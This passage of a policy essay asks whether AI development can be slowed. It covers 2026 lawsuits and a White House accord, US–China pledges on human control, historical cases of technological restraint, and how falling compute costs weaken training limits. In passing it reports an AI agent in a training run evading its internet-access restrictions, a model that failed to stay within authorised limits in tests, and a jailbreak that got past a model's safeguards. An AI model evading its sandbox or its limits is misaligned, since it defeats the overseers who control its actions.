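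The case is moving slowly. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to private arbitration, but in November a judge refused to let it split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The decision did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement.

Four non-profit groups asked a California court on 12 November to prevent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's company from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The groups argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's property, including their computers. The companies are also being sued for agreeing to slow down.

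### What governments have agreed to

President Trump rejected the idea of pacing within two days of Amodei's essay. He called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

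Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into other systems, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have a committee of its board review the results.

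After the companies met with officials on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord shows that rival American companies can quickly accept common safety measures when the president invites them to. Amodei had wanted the government to bring the companies together, and it did, but to discuss audits rather than the speed of development. Each auditor would work for the company it audits, and a company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord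 binding.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September on an emergency system for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to share ways of keeping human judgement "firmly in command" of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

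The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes a more general account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". President Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

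This may be the most relevant result of any of the talks for predicting AI succession, because it concerns who makes the decisions. Two governments could keep racing to build better AI and still refuse to let it command their armies. But neither could easily check what the other's weapons software does, and the reports mention no inspections or penalties. A statement of intent like this is mainly useful as a sign that both leaders recognise the same danger.

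Trump and Xi do not agree about limits on AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Xi has called for more international cooperation and wider access to AI for poorer countries, which might spread the technology faster. The meeting took place amid new friction over American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

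The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* had already criticised Amodei's proposal, comparing it to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and saying that a global framework without China would not be global. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that Amodei openly wished in his essay to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. This was probably meant to reassure Washington, but it also gave Beijing a good reason to refuse, because a country that is behind has little to gain from an agreement intended to keep it there. *China Daily* objected to China's exclusion, so we can't infer from its criticism whether China would reject a slowdown on equal terms.

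### Pauses that needed no agreement

Some of the clearest slowdowns came from a single company or government. The Indian Express reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training of its latest model for a little over two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

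The American government also intervened in June 2026, when it kept Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline because of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. On the seventh day, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the government's demand for a fix was impossible to meet, since a model that can write secure code can also find weaknesses in it. The administration had halted a leading company's product even though it opposes guardrails. But it blocked only the use of that model, and Anthropic could go on developing new ones.

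These cases count against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. OpenAI accepted delays during a close race when it saw a specific danger in its own systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a firm slows down alone if the risk is high enough. But OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to stop, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers. A company has much less reason to stop alone over a danger that all developers are creating together.

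Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is strong evidence for the coordination-failure argument, since a company that had staked its reputation on caution decided it could not promise to stop while others raced. But the new policy is also close to what the race models recommend, which is to hold back when you are well ahead or when your rivals hold back too, and seven months later Amodei asked Anthropic's rivals to hold back.

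### How much a few years can prove

No agreement to slow AI yet has all four of the things it needs. The companies now say they share an interest in such an agreement, but American law may forbid them to act on it together. The accord includes audits but no penalty, and its signatories made no promise about speed. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents.

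This record is discouraging for anyone who hoped agreement would come easily. It is less useful for testing the claim that humanity cannot agree to *stop*, because hardly anyone with power has tried. Except for the 2025 statement, the appeals and talks were about slowing down, developing tools or exchanging information. Even if all the companies had agreed to Amodei's plan, they would still have been building more powerful AI. A successful pacing agreement would not refute that claim either, but it would show that rivals can accept limits and check on each other, which stopping would also require.

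The failures also seem to depend on who was in office. In 2023 governments were holding summits and founding safety institutes while the companies dismissed a pause. In 2026 the companies asked for help slowing down and the American president refused. Several leading Democrats have called for sweeping regulation of AI, and the Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections. A government and an industry could plausibly both want to slow down at the same time, though China would still have to join them, or at least not take advantage of the slowdown.

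Almost four years is also a short time in which to expect an international agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first use of nuclear weapons. Suppose the chance of the main powers agreeing to limit AI is 5 per cent in any given year. The chance of no agreement in four years is then $0.95^4$, or about 81 per cent, so the record is what we should expect. If the yearly chance were 20 per cent, we would still see no agreement 41 per cent of the time. If it were 50 per cent, the chance of no agreement would be about 6 per cent, and four years without one would be a surprise. The record is therefore good evidence against a high yearly chance, but very weak evidence that the chance is zero rather than small.

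People who expect AI to advance quickly can accept all this and still be pessimistic. If the chance of an agreement is 5 per cent a year, it is about 79 per cent over thirty years but only 14 per cent over three. If Christiano is right that AI is about to automate AI research, the time available may be closer to three years. But the yearly chance could rise. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of companies that had ignored the 2023 letter were calling for a slower pace, and a more serious accident might persuade governments as well.

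## What past cases of technological restraint show

Rulers and scientists have tried to hold back inventions for more than five hundred years, and some have succeeded. Restraint doesn't always fail, so its past failures don't prove that AI succession is inevitable. But restraint may work only for technologies that nobody badly wants, and companies and governments badly want AI.

### Four ways of holding back

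Restraint is a decision not to build, use or spread a technology that people could build. The most complete kind is never building it. In the 1950s Edward Teller, who helped to design the hydrogen bomb, wanted a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. People can also delay a technology. According to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. People can build a technology and not use it, as the nuclear powers have done with their bombs in every war since 1945. Or they can use it themselves and try to stop others from getting it, as Britain did with its textile machines.

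Different kinds of restraint would affect AI succession differently. If nobody ever built superhuman AI, there would be no successor. A delay would only postpone succession, unless people used the time to make it avoidable. Limiting the spread of superhuman AI would leave its owners free to hand power to it. Restraint in using AI would mean building superhuman systems but refusing to let them make the final decisions, which would prevent succession for as long as every owner kept refusing.

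Matthijs Maas, then studying AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compiled about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint and abandonment, many of which he said needed much more analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay drawn from this work, he describes English inventors who avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and a Soviet committee that cancelled an early version of the internet. He argues that people at the time thought many of these technologies were inevitable, and that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than we would expect if states had followed only their rational interests.

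Some of the 160 cases are probably not restraint, because projects can fail on cost or performance without anyone resisting them. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to its image, since American buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and dreamed of touring. But batteries then had a short range, so anyone who wanted to tour needed a petrol car. He also lists an American plan to reflect radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The United States launched the needles in 1963 but lost interest because communications satellites worked better.

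Maas accepts that some sponsors abandoned projects because they thought them unworkable or too expensive. He finds treaties, public pressure or genuine concern about risk in only a few cases, and those are the ones useful for this question.

### The irreplaceable-advantage test

Barnett and colleagues argue that efforts to prevent a technology's development fail when the technology gives adopters quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages that they cannot get in any other way. Countries could turn down nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also make electricity. But nuclear weapons had no substitute because they were far more powerful than any other bomb, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning is a counterexample, but they think it proves little, because cloning would take decades or centuries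 to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

This is a sensible test, though people can be slow to adopt even an irreplaceable technology. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time.

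It also matters who would benefit. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) estimates that geoengineering, which could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Scientists and campaigners have still prevented most of the research. But the whole world would share the benefits, so no single government or company has a strong reason to defy them. Korzekwa regards this uncertainty about who gains as the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation.

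For each case we need to know whether people could build the technology, what someone would have gained by breaking the restraint, whether a substitute existed, what enforced the restraint, and how long it lasted.

### Nuclear weapons

Taken strictly, the test predicts that any state able to build a nuclear weapon will build one. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He had earlier warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003), but China was the only country to join the nuclear powers that year, bringing the total to five.

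Nine states have nuclear weapons today, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual assessment by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. They are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy's forecast is close to what determinists need, a prediction about a technology that gives a huge advantage, but it was badly wrong.

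Many more states could have built nuclear weapons than did. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says states abandoned most of them. Sweden had the engineers and reactors but gave up its programme in the late 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine gave up the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union, though Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

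Some of these states, such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea, had a substitute for a bomb of their own, because the United States had promised to retaliate if anyone attacked them. When South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s, the United States threatened to reconsider their alliance, and Seoul backed down. Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that these cases therefore don't refute their test. But unlike coal, which occurs naturally, this substitute was a policy that governments created to make restraint bearable for their allies. In the race models, promising the loser a good share of the winner's gains has the same effect.

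Protest may also have helped a little. *Efficacy of AI activism*, a study of campaigns against several technologies, estimates that protesters raised the chance that Sweden would give up its nuclear weapons programme by 1 to 15 percentage points, and the chance that Kazakhstan would give up its nuclear weapons by 5 to 15. These are rough guesses by an author who spent only a few hours on each case and has joined protests against AI.

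Nuclear restraint failed among the great powers. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control nuclear raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested a bomb, four years after the Americans. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 studies, reports one explanation of why the Baruch Plan failed while the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded. In that account, the Soviet Union saw the earlier plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By 1968 the two superpowers could destroy each other, and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

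The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons and agreed to limit their spread only once both had them. If that agreement depended on a shared idea of what a stable balance would look like, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share such an idea. A plan that preserves one country's lead would probably meet the same objection that the Soviet Union raised in 1946 to the American plan for international control of atomic energy.

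The agreements that followed are now in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year of the other's facilities (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming properly. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, which says it is too early for that.

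SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The total has fallen for decades, but SIPRI expects it to start rising. China's arsenal, now about 620 warheads, is growing faster than any other. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other states forgo the bomb in return for the nuclear powers moving towards disarmament. The treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed statement for the third time in a row. There is still some interest in new limits. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report in November that the three countries were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals.

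The spread of nuclear weapons provides the kind of long record, with known dates, that we need to judge whether an outcome is eventually inevitable, but the record is ambiguous. Six states, counting South Africa, have acquired the bomb since Kennedy's forecast in 1963, or about one every ten and a half years. None has joined since North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, which suggests the yearly risk may have fallen. But the treaties that helped keep the risk low are weakening, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has given other governments a reason to regret disarmament.

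### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the real cause until 1992.

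Korzekwa calls this the best example he can think of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* uses the convention to show how hard it would be to verify limits on military AI. A rival could not tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory by looking at the outside of the building, and it could not tell what a drone's software does by watching the drone fly.

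Yet the convention survived twenty years of Soviet cheating, probably because the cheating gained the Soviet Union very little. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops, and a country with nuclear weapons already had a more reliable way to threaten its enemies. The United States lost almost nothing by keeping its promise. A secret AI project of the same length might give one country a decisive lead, so an AI treaty could not leave as much room for cheating. However, a large data centre is much harder to hide than a fermenter, which would make cheating easier to detect.

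### Genes, clones and edited babies

In 1974 biologists paused some genetic experiments before anyone had been hurt. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with guidelines that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment.

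*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) claims that everyone observed the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. It is a secondary source, but the claim is plausible. Few laboratories could do the work, governments paid for most of it, and the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the basic technique and had the most to gain by carrying on. Complying also required little sacrifice, because researchers only had to delay the work for a few months while they waited for rules they could help write.

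The rules came under strain once there was money to be made. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the gene for insulin used a carrier molecule that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers later said they had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Thorsteinson, who has written about running university AI safety groups, cites the 1974 pause but doubts that a voluntary moratorium would work for AI. He is probably right, because AI companies compete for far more money than biologists did.

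Restraint on human cloning has held since Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method twenty years later, but nobody has shown credible evidence of a cloned baby, even though some countries, including the United States, have no national law that specifically bans it. Cloning a baby is probably possible, but Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, and few people would accept that rate for children. People who want a baby also have other ways to have one.

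Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and there was no rush to follow him. Grace thinks genetically modifying people would make countries more competitive, and she finds it notable that they barely pursue it despite having no explicit agreement against it.

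Determinists can reasonably reply that editing human embryos offers little immediate reward. The gene-edited twins born in China in 2018 will not finish school until the mid-2030s. A government that wanted cleverer engineers would wait two decades for the first of them, and parents who want to avoid a genetic disease can usually screen embryos instead. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether disgust and law would hold back a technology that brought benefits within a year.

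### Bans that failed

Barnett and colleagues support their test with three failed attempts at restraint. The first is printing, which Catholic monarchs of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to control by licensing and censorship without stopping the growth of Protestantism. In January 1535 King Francis I of France banned all printing on pain of death, but he abandoned the ban within weeks. Printers in Geneva and Basel, beyond the reach of French courts, kept supplying French readers.

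But censorship did work in some places. Protestantism never gained much ground in Spain or Italy, where inquisitors policed both books and readers. The Ottoman Empire is also a difficult case for determinists, because its Muslims had no press printing books in Arabic script until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether sultans forbade such printing or readers preferred manuscripts, and the same difficulty affects Maas's list.

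From the 1770s Parliament banned the export of textile machinery, and it already forbade skilled workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had managed work in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States after memorizing the designs. Within about a year he had machines running in Rhode Island, roughly two decades after Richard Arkwright had patented them in England. Parliament lifted the ban on machinery in 1843. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that England did not meaningfully slow the spread of its industrial technology. Two of the Mechanize founders wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for the Mechanize essay, but the history supports the paper's conclusion.

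The third failure was the American attempt to restrict encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains that American arms export rules classed encryption techniques as military equipment until 1996. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. The government investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charging him. His supporters printed the code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer. Barnett and colleagues say that the effort to control encryption, including a plan to build a government back door into telephones, collapsed within five years.

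Export controls on strong encryption worked fairly well for decades, when it came in machines that customs officers could stop. They failed once encryption could be distributed as a computer file.

These failures also provide little evidence about whether rivals who all fear a technology can restrain themselves together. In each case, one authority tried to keep something from people who wanted it and had not agreed to go without it. Britain was using its spinning machines as fast as it could build them, and American mill owners had no reason to help it stay ahead. American limits on selling advanced chips to China resemble Britain's ban much more closely than they resemble a moratorium.

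### The cases compared

| Case | Could people build it? | Gain from breaking ranks | Substitute | What enforced restraint | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes, in dozens of states | Very large | An ally's protection | Treaty, inspections, pressure from allies | Since 1968, with four new nuclear states, one of which disarmed |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Small, since they are hard to use | Nuclear weapons | Treaty without inspectors, disgust | Since 1972, but the Soviet Union cheated for twenty years |
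| Risky recombinant DNA work | Yes | Credit for a discovery | Safer experiments | Colleagues, then funders | Seven months, then guidelines |
| Human cloning | Probably | Small and slow | Other ways to have a child | National laws, disgust | Since 1997 |
| Heritable genome editing | Yes, but not safely | Small and slow | Embryo screening | National laws, prison | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Censorship of printing | Yes | Large | Copying by hand, far slower | Censors and courts | Weeks in France, centuries in Spain |
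| British ban on machinery exports | Yes | Large | Hand spinning, far dearer | Customs officers | About twenty years before an American copy |
| American encryption controls | Yes | Large and immediate | Weak encryption | Export licences | Decades for machines, five years for software |

The irreplaceable-advantage test fits most of these cases. Restraint failed or held only locally where the gain was large and the substitutes were poor, and it lasted best where the gain was small or slow. The exception is the spread of nuclear weapons, which governments worked for decades to limit by supplying a substitute and punishing defectors. If AI gives its owners a quick and overwhelming advantage, as its builders expect, only an effort on the scale of nuclear diplomacy is likely to restrain it.

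None of the technologies in the table was likely to ruin whoever built it first, and AI could be different. Grace argues that people would have no use for a kind of AI that would destroy its makers, so no economic force would push them to build it, and they would do so only by mistake. In the race models, this is the point at which a disaster would be bad enough for each side to pause for its own sake. But such a mistake is a serious possibility, because governments and companies disagree about the danger and may consider only the gains.

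### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A trained AI model is a file, like Zimmermann's program. Some companies already publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no government could call back every copy. But making an advanced model still takes thousands of scarce chips in buildings that satellites can photograph, and in that respect AI is more like enriched uranium than encryption. Restraint is therefore much more promising before training than after release, though it will become harder if the cost of training keeps falling.

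AI also has a very wide range of uses. Only one air force would have bought Teller's giant bomb, while an AI company can sell each new model to hospitals, banks and schools while it develops the next. Maas notes that abandoned technologies often took a long time to develop, with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell in the meantime. Often a single institution controlled them, or the public disliked them. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI, which makes restraint less likely. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, makes a stronger claim in a book quoted in *Efficacy of AI activism*, writing that for technologies with such general uses "proliferation is the default".

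Refusing to use AI is also harder than refusing to use nuclear weapons, because AI has commercial value. A nuclear power gets most of what it wants from its bombs without detonating them, because having them deters its enemies. A company earns nothing from an AI system that it never runs. It could run the system and still make the final decisions itself, but whether that would put it at a disadvantage depends on markets, so we can't settle it by looking at the history of weapons.

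Researchers also give very different odds of an AI catastrophe, whereas everyone could see what a nuclear weapon did after August 1945. Hatz lists this among the common objections to the nuclear comparison, along with the digital form of AI, the role of private companies and the speed of development. She replies that the comparison can still be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The biologists of 1974 also disagreed about the danger of their work, and they paused to find out how dangerous it was. After Asilomar they learned fairly quickly that most of the work was safer than they had feared, but nobody can count on that with AI.

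In several famous cases, people refused a technology only after using it. One reader of *Efficacy of AI activism* objected that this would be too late for human-level AI, and the author agreed that restraint would have to come before deployment. Recombinant DNA, cloning and genome editing are better precedents in this respect. Korzekwa argues that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so halving the number halves the risk, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Regulating AI as successfully as nuclear power would then not be enough. The non-proliferation record also looks less reassuring by this standard. There are only nine nuclear states where Kennedy feared 25, but even one owner of uncontrollable AI would be too many.

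### What the record leaves out

We can't tell from lists like these how often restraint succeeds, because nobody knows how many opportunities for it there were. Histories cover wars and bombs far more than weapons that were never built. Maas adds that when a state refuses a promising technology, people later assume it could never have worked. Both habits make restraint look rarer than it was.

Other errors make restraint look more common than it was. Some refused technologies were worthless, and someone looking for examples of restraint will be inclined to count them. Suppose people considered 100 technologies, built 70 and dropped 30, and historians recorded all 70 but only 10 of the 30. Restraint would appear to have happened in 10 cases out of 80, or 12.5 per cent, when the true figure was 30 per cent. But if 20 of the 30 would never have worked, only 80 were real options, and 12.5 per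 cent was correct. The two errors cancel out in this invented example, but nobody knows whether they do in the real record.

The people who choose the cases also have opinions about AI. Barnett and colleagues, who sell automation, picked cases where restraint failed. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, a group that takes the risks of AI seriously, collects cases where restraint succeeded. It is clear about the quality of its evidence, marking three cases as investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and a longer list as merely plausible.

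Every success can also be reversed. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as nearly taboo until the chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Secret cheating can also look like success, as it did in the Soviet Union until 1992. And the worst possible failure would leave no historians to record it, so the absence so far of a full nuclear war is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems.

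## Whether restraint can last as AI gets cheaper

A ban that a few governments can enforce on a few companies today may be impossible to enforce on thousands of small developers in twenty years. Each year, developers need less computation and money to reach a given level of AI capability, so more of them can afford it. Inspectors then have more developers to watch, any of whom might break the rules. This is the best argument for the fourth premise, that any restraint people achieve will not last. The argument depends on how fast costs fall, whether they would keep falling under a ban, and whether enforcement can improve quickly enough to compensate.

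### How fast the cost falls

Training an AI model gets cheaper partly because chips improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the computation a dollar could buy from AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021.

Developers also improve algorithmic efficiency, reaching the same capability with less computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the arithmetic operations needed to train a program to match AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in photographs. By 2019 developers needed 44 times fewer operations, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. The two kinds of progress multiply. Training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard image test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

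Progress in language models is harder to measure, because old models fail today's tests completely and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale to get round this. They assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on the number of operations $F$ used to train it:

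$$C=k\log F+b$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra computation helps, and $b$ measures how good the developer's methods and data are. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with $e^{\Delta b/k}$ times less computation. Ho and colleagues estimate $\Delta b$ at 0.297 and $k$ at 0.168, so the computation needed falls about sixfold each year.

That figure is very uncertain. The estimate of $k$ comes from twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no gain, to 50. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The group's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold,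 and suggests that most of the gain may come from better data.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. MIRI's best guess for the following year was 20 times, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. For each level of test scores, MIRI tracked the least computation anyone had used to reach it. This measures how quickly followers catch up, and followers can train on the output of better models, a technique called distillation.

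Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two wastefully trained models were driving MIRI's result. He withdrew the objection when MIRI's analyst removed them and the median stayed at 16. He still thinks the method overstates progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests and newer models do more of their computation when answering questions. But he agrees that a threefold gain, the standard estimate for 2012 to 2023, is too low for catching up. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he forecast roughly a thirteenfold fall over the next year for one level of capability, which is much closer to MIRI's twentyfold forecast than the published ranges suggest.

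Developers and their customers must also pay to run a trained model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of achieving a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025, and attributed about a threefold fall to better algorithms. Some earlier estimates ran as high as a thousandfold, partly because they used the price per word and ignored how many more words recent models produce while reasoning. Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year.

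### How a limit on computation decays

Suppose governments forbid training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report them. If that limit stays fixed, developers will still need fewer operations each year to build the AI systems it was meant to prevent. The table shows how many operations they would need after five years, and how many chips could do the work in a month. It assumes that each chip sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, roughly what one of Nvidia's leading chips of 2022 achieves in practice.

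| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | Chips needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{26}$ | About 96,000 |
| Threefold | $4.1\times10^{23}$ | About 400 |
| Sixfold | $1.3\times10^{22}$ | About 12 |
| Twentyfold | $3.1\times10^{19}$ | One, for less than a day |

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for training sixfold each year, a run that takes 96,000 chips today would take about twelve in five years. Satellites can photograph a building that holds 96,000 chips, but they couldn't spot twelve chips in a cupboard. Better chips would also lower the cost. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $2,300 in five years, or about $73,000 if the yearly gain from algorithms is threefold.

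The bottom row is a reason to distrust long extrapolations. After ten years of twentyfold annual gains, a developer could match a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations using about $10^{13}$, which a phone can perform in under a minute. That is absurd, so the rate must eventually slow. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, and say they lack the data to test this.

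Governments could start with a lower limit, but that would delay a given capability by only a fixed amount of time. MIRI's proposed treaty sets a limit of $10^{24}$ operations, a hundred times lower than $10^{26}$. The lower limit would delay the same capability by about four years if efficiency triples annually, and by about two and a half if it grows sixfold. Governments could also lower the limit every year, but it would soon restrict harmless work. Pilz and colleagues report that DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with about $10^{20}$ operations. A limit that started at $10^{26}$ and fell sixfold each year to match efficiency gains would reach that level in less than eight years.

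A fixed limit on training computation would not freeze AI capability either. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale even if training computation stayed constant. The most capable models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so a limit at the current level might roughly halve the pace. That slowdown would be useful, but it would not be a moratorium on superintelligence.

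### Wider access and a moving frontier

Cheaper training lets more people build a given system, but it also lets the richest developers build better ones. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect.

Suppose that training an AI system able to run a company unaided takes $10^{26}$ operations. A large laboratory has the budget for that today, while a medium-sized firm has the budget for $10^{24}$ and a student for $10^{21}$. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the firm will be able to train such a system after about two and a half years and the student after a little over six. By then, the laboratory can use its original budget to train a system that would have taken $10^{31}$ operations at the start, so it will still be a hundred thousand times ahead of the student in effective computation.

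This makes restraint easier to enforce in its early years than falling costs would suggest. The companies that invest the most will probably reach dangerous capabilities first, so governments can begin by watching only those few. Those companies may also be able to use their lead to protect everyone else, for example by finding and fixing software weaknesses before others have models that can exploit them.

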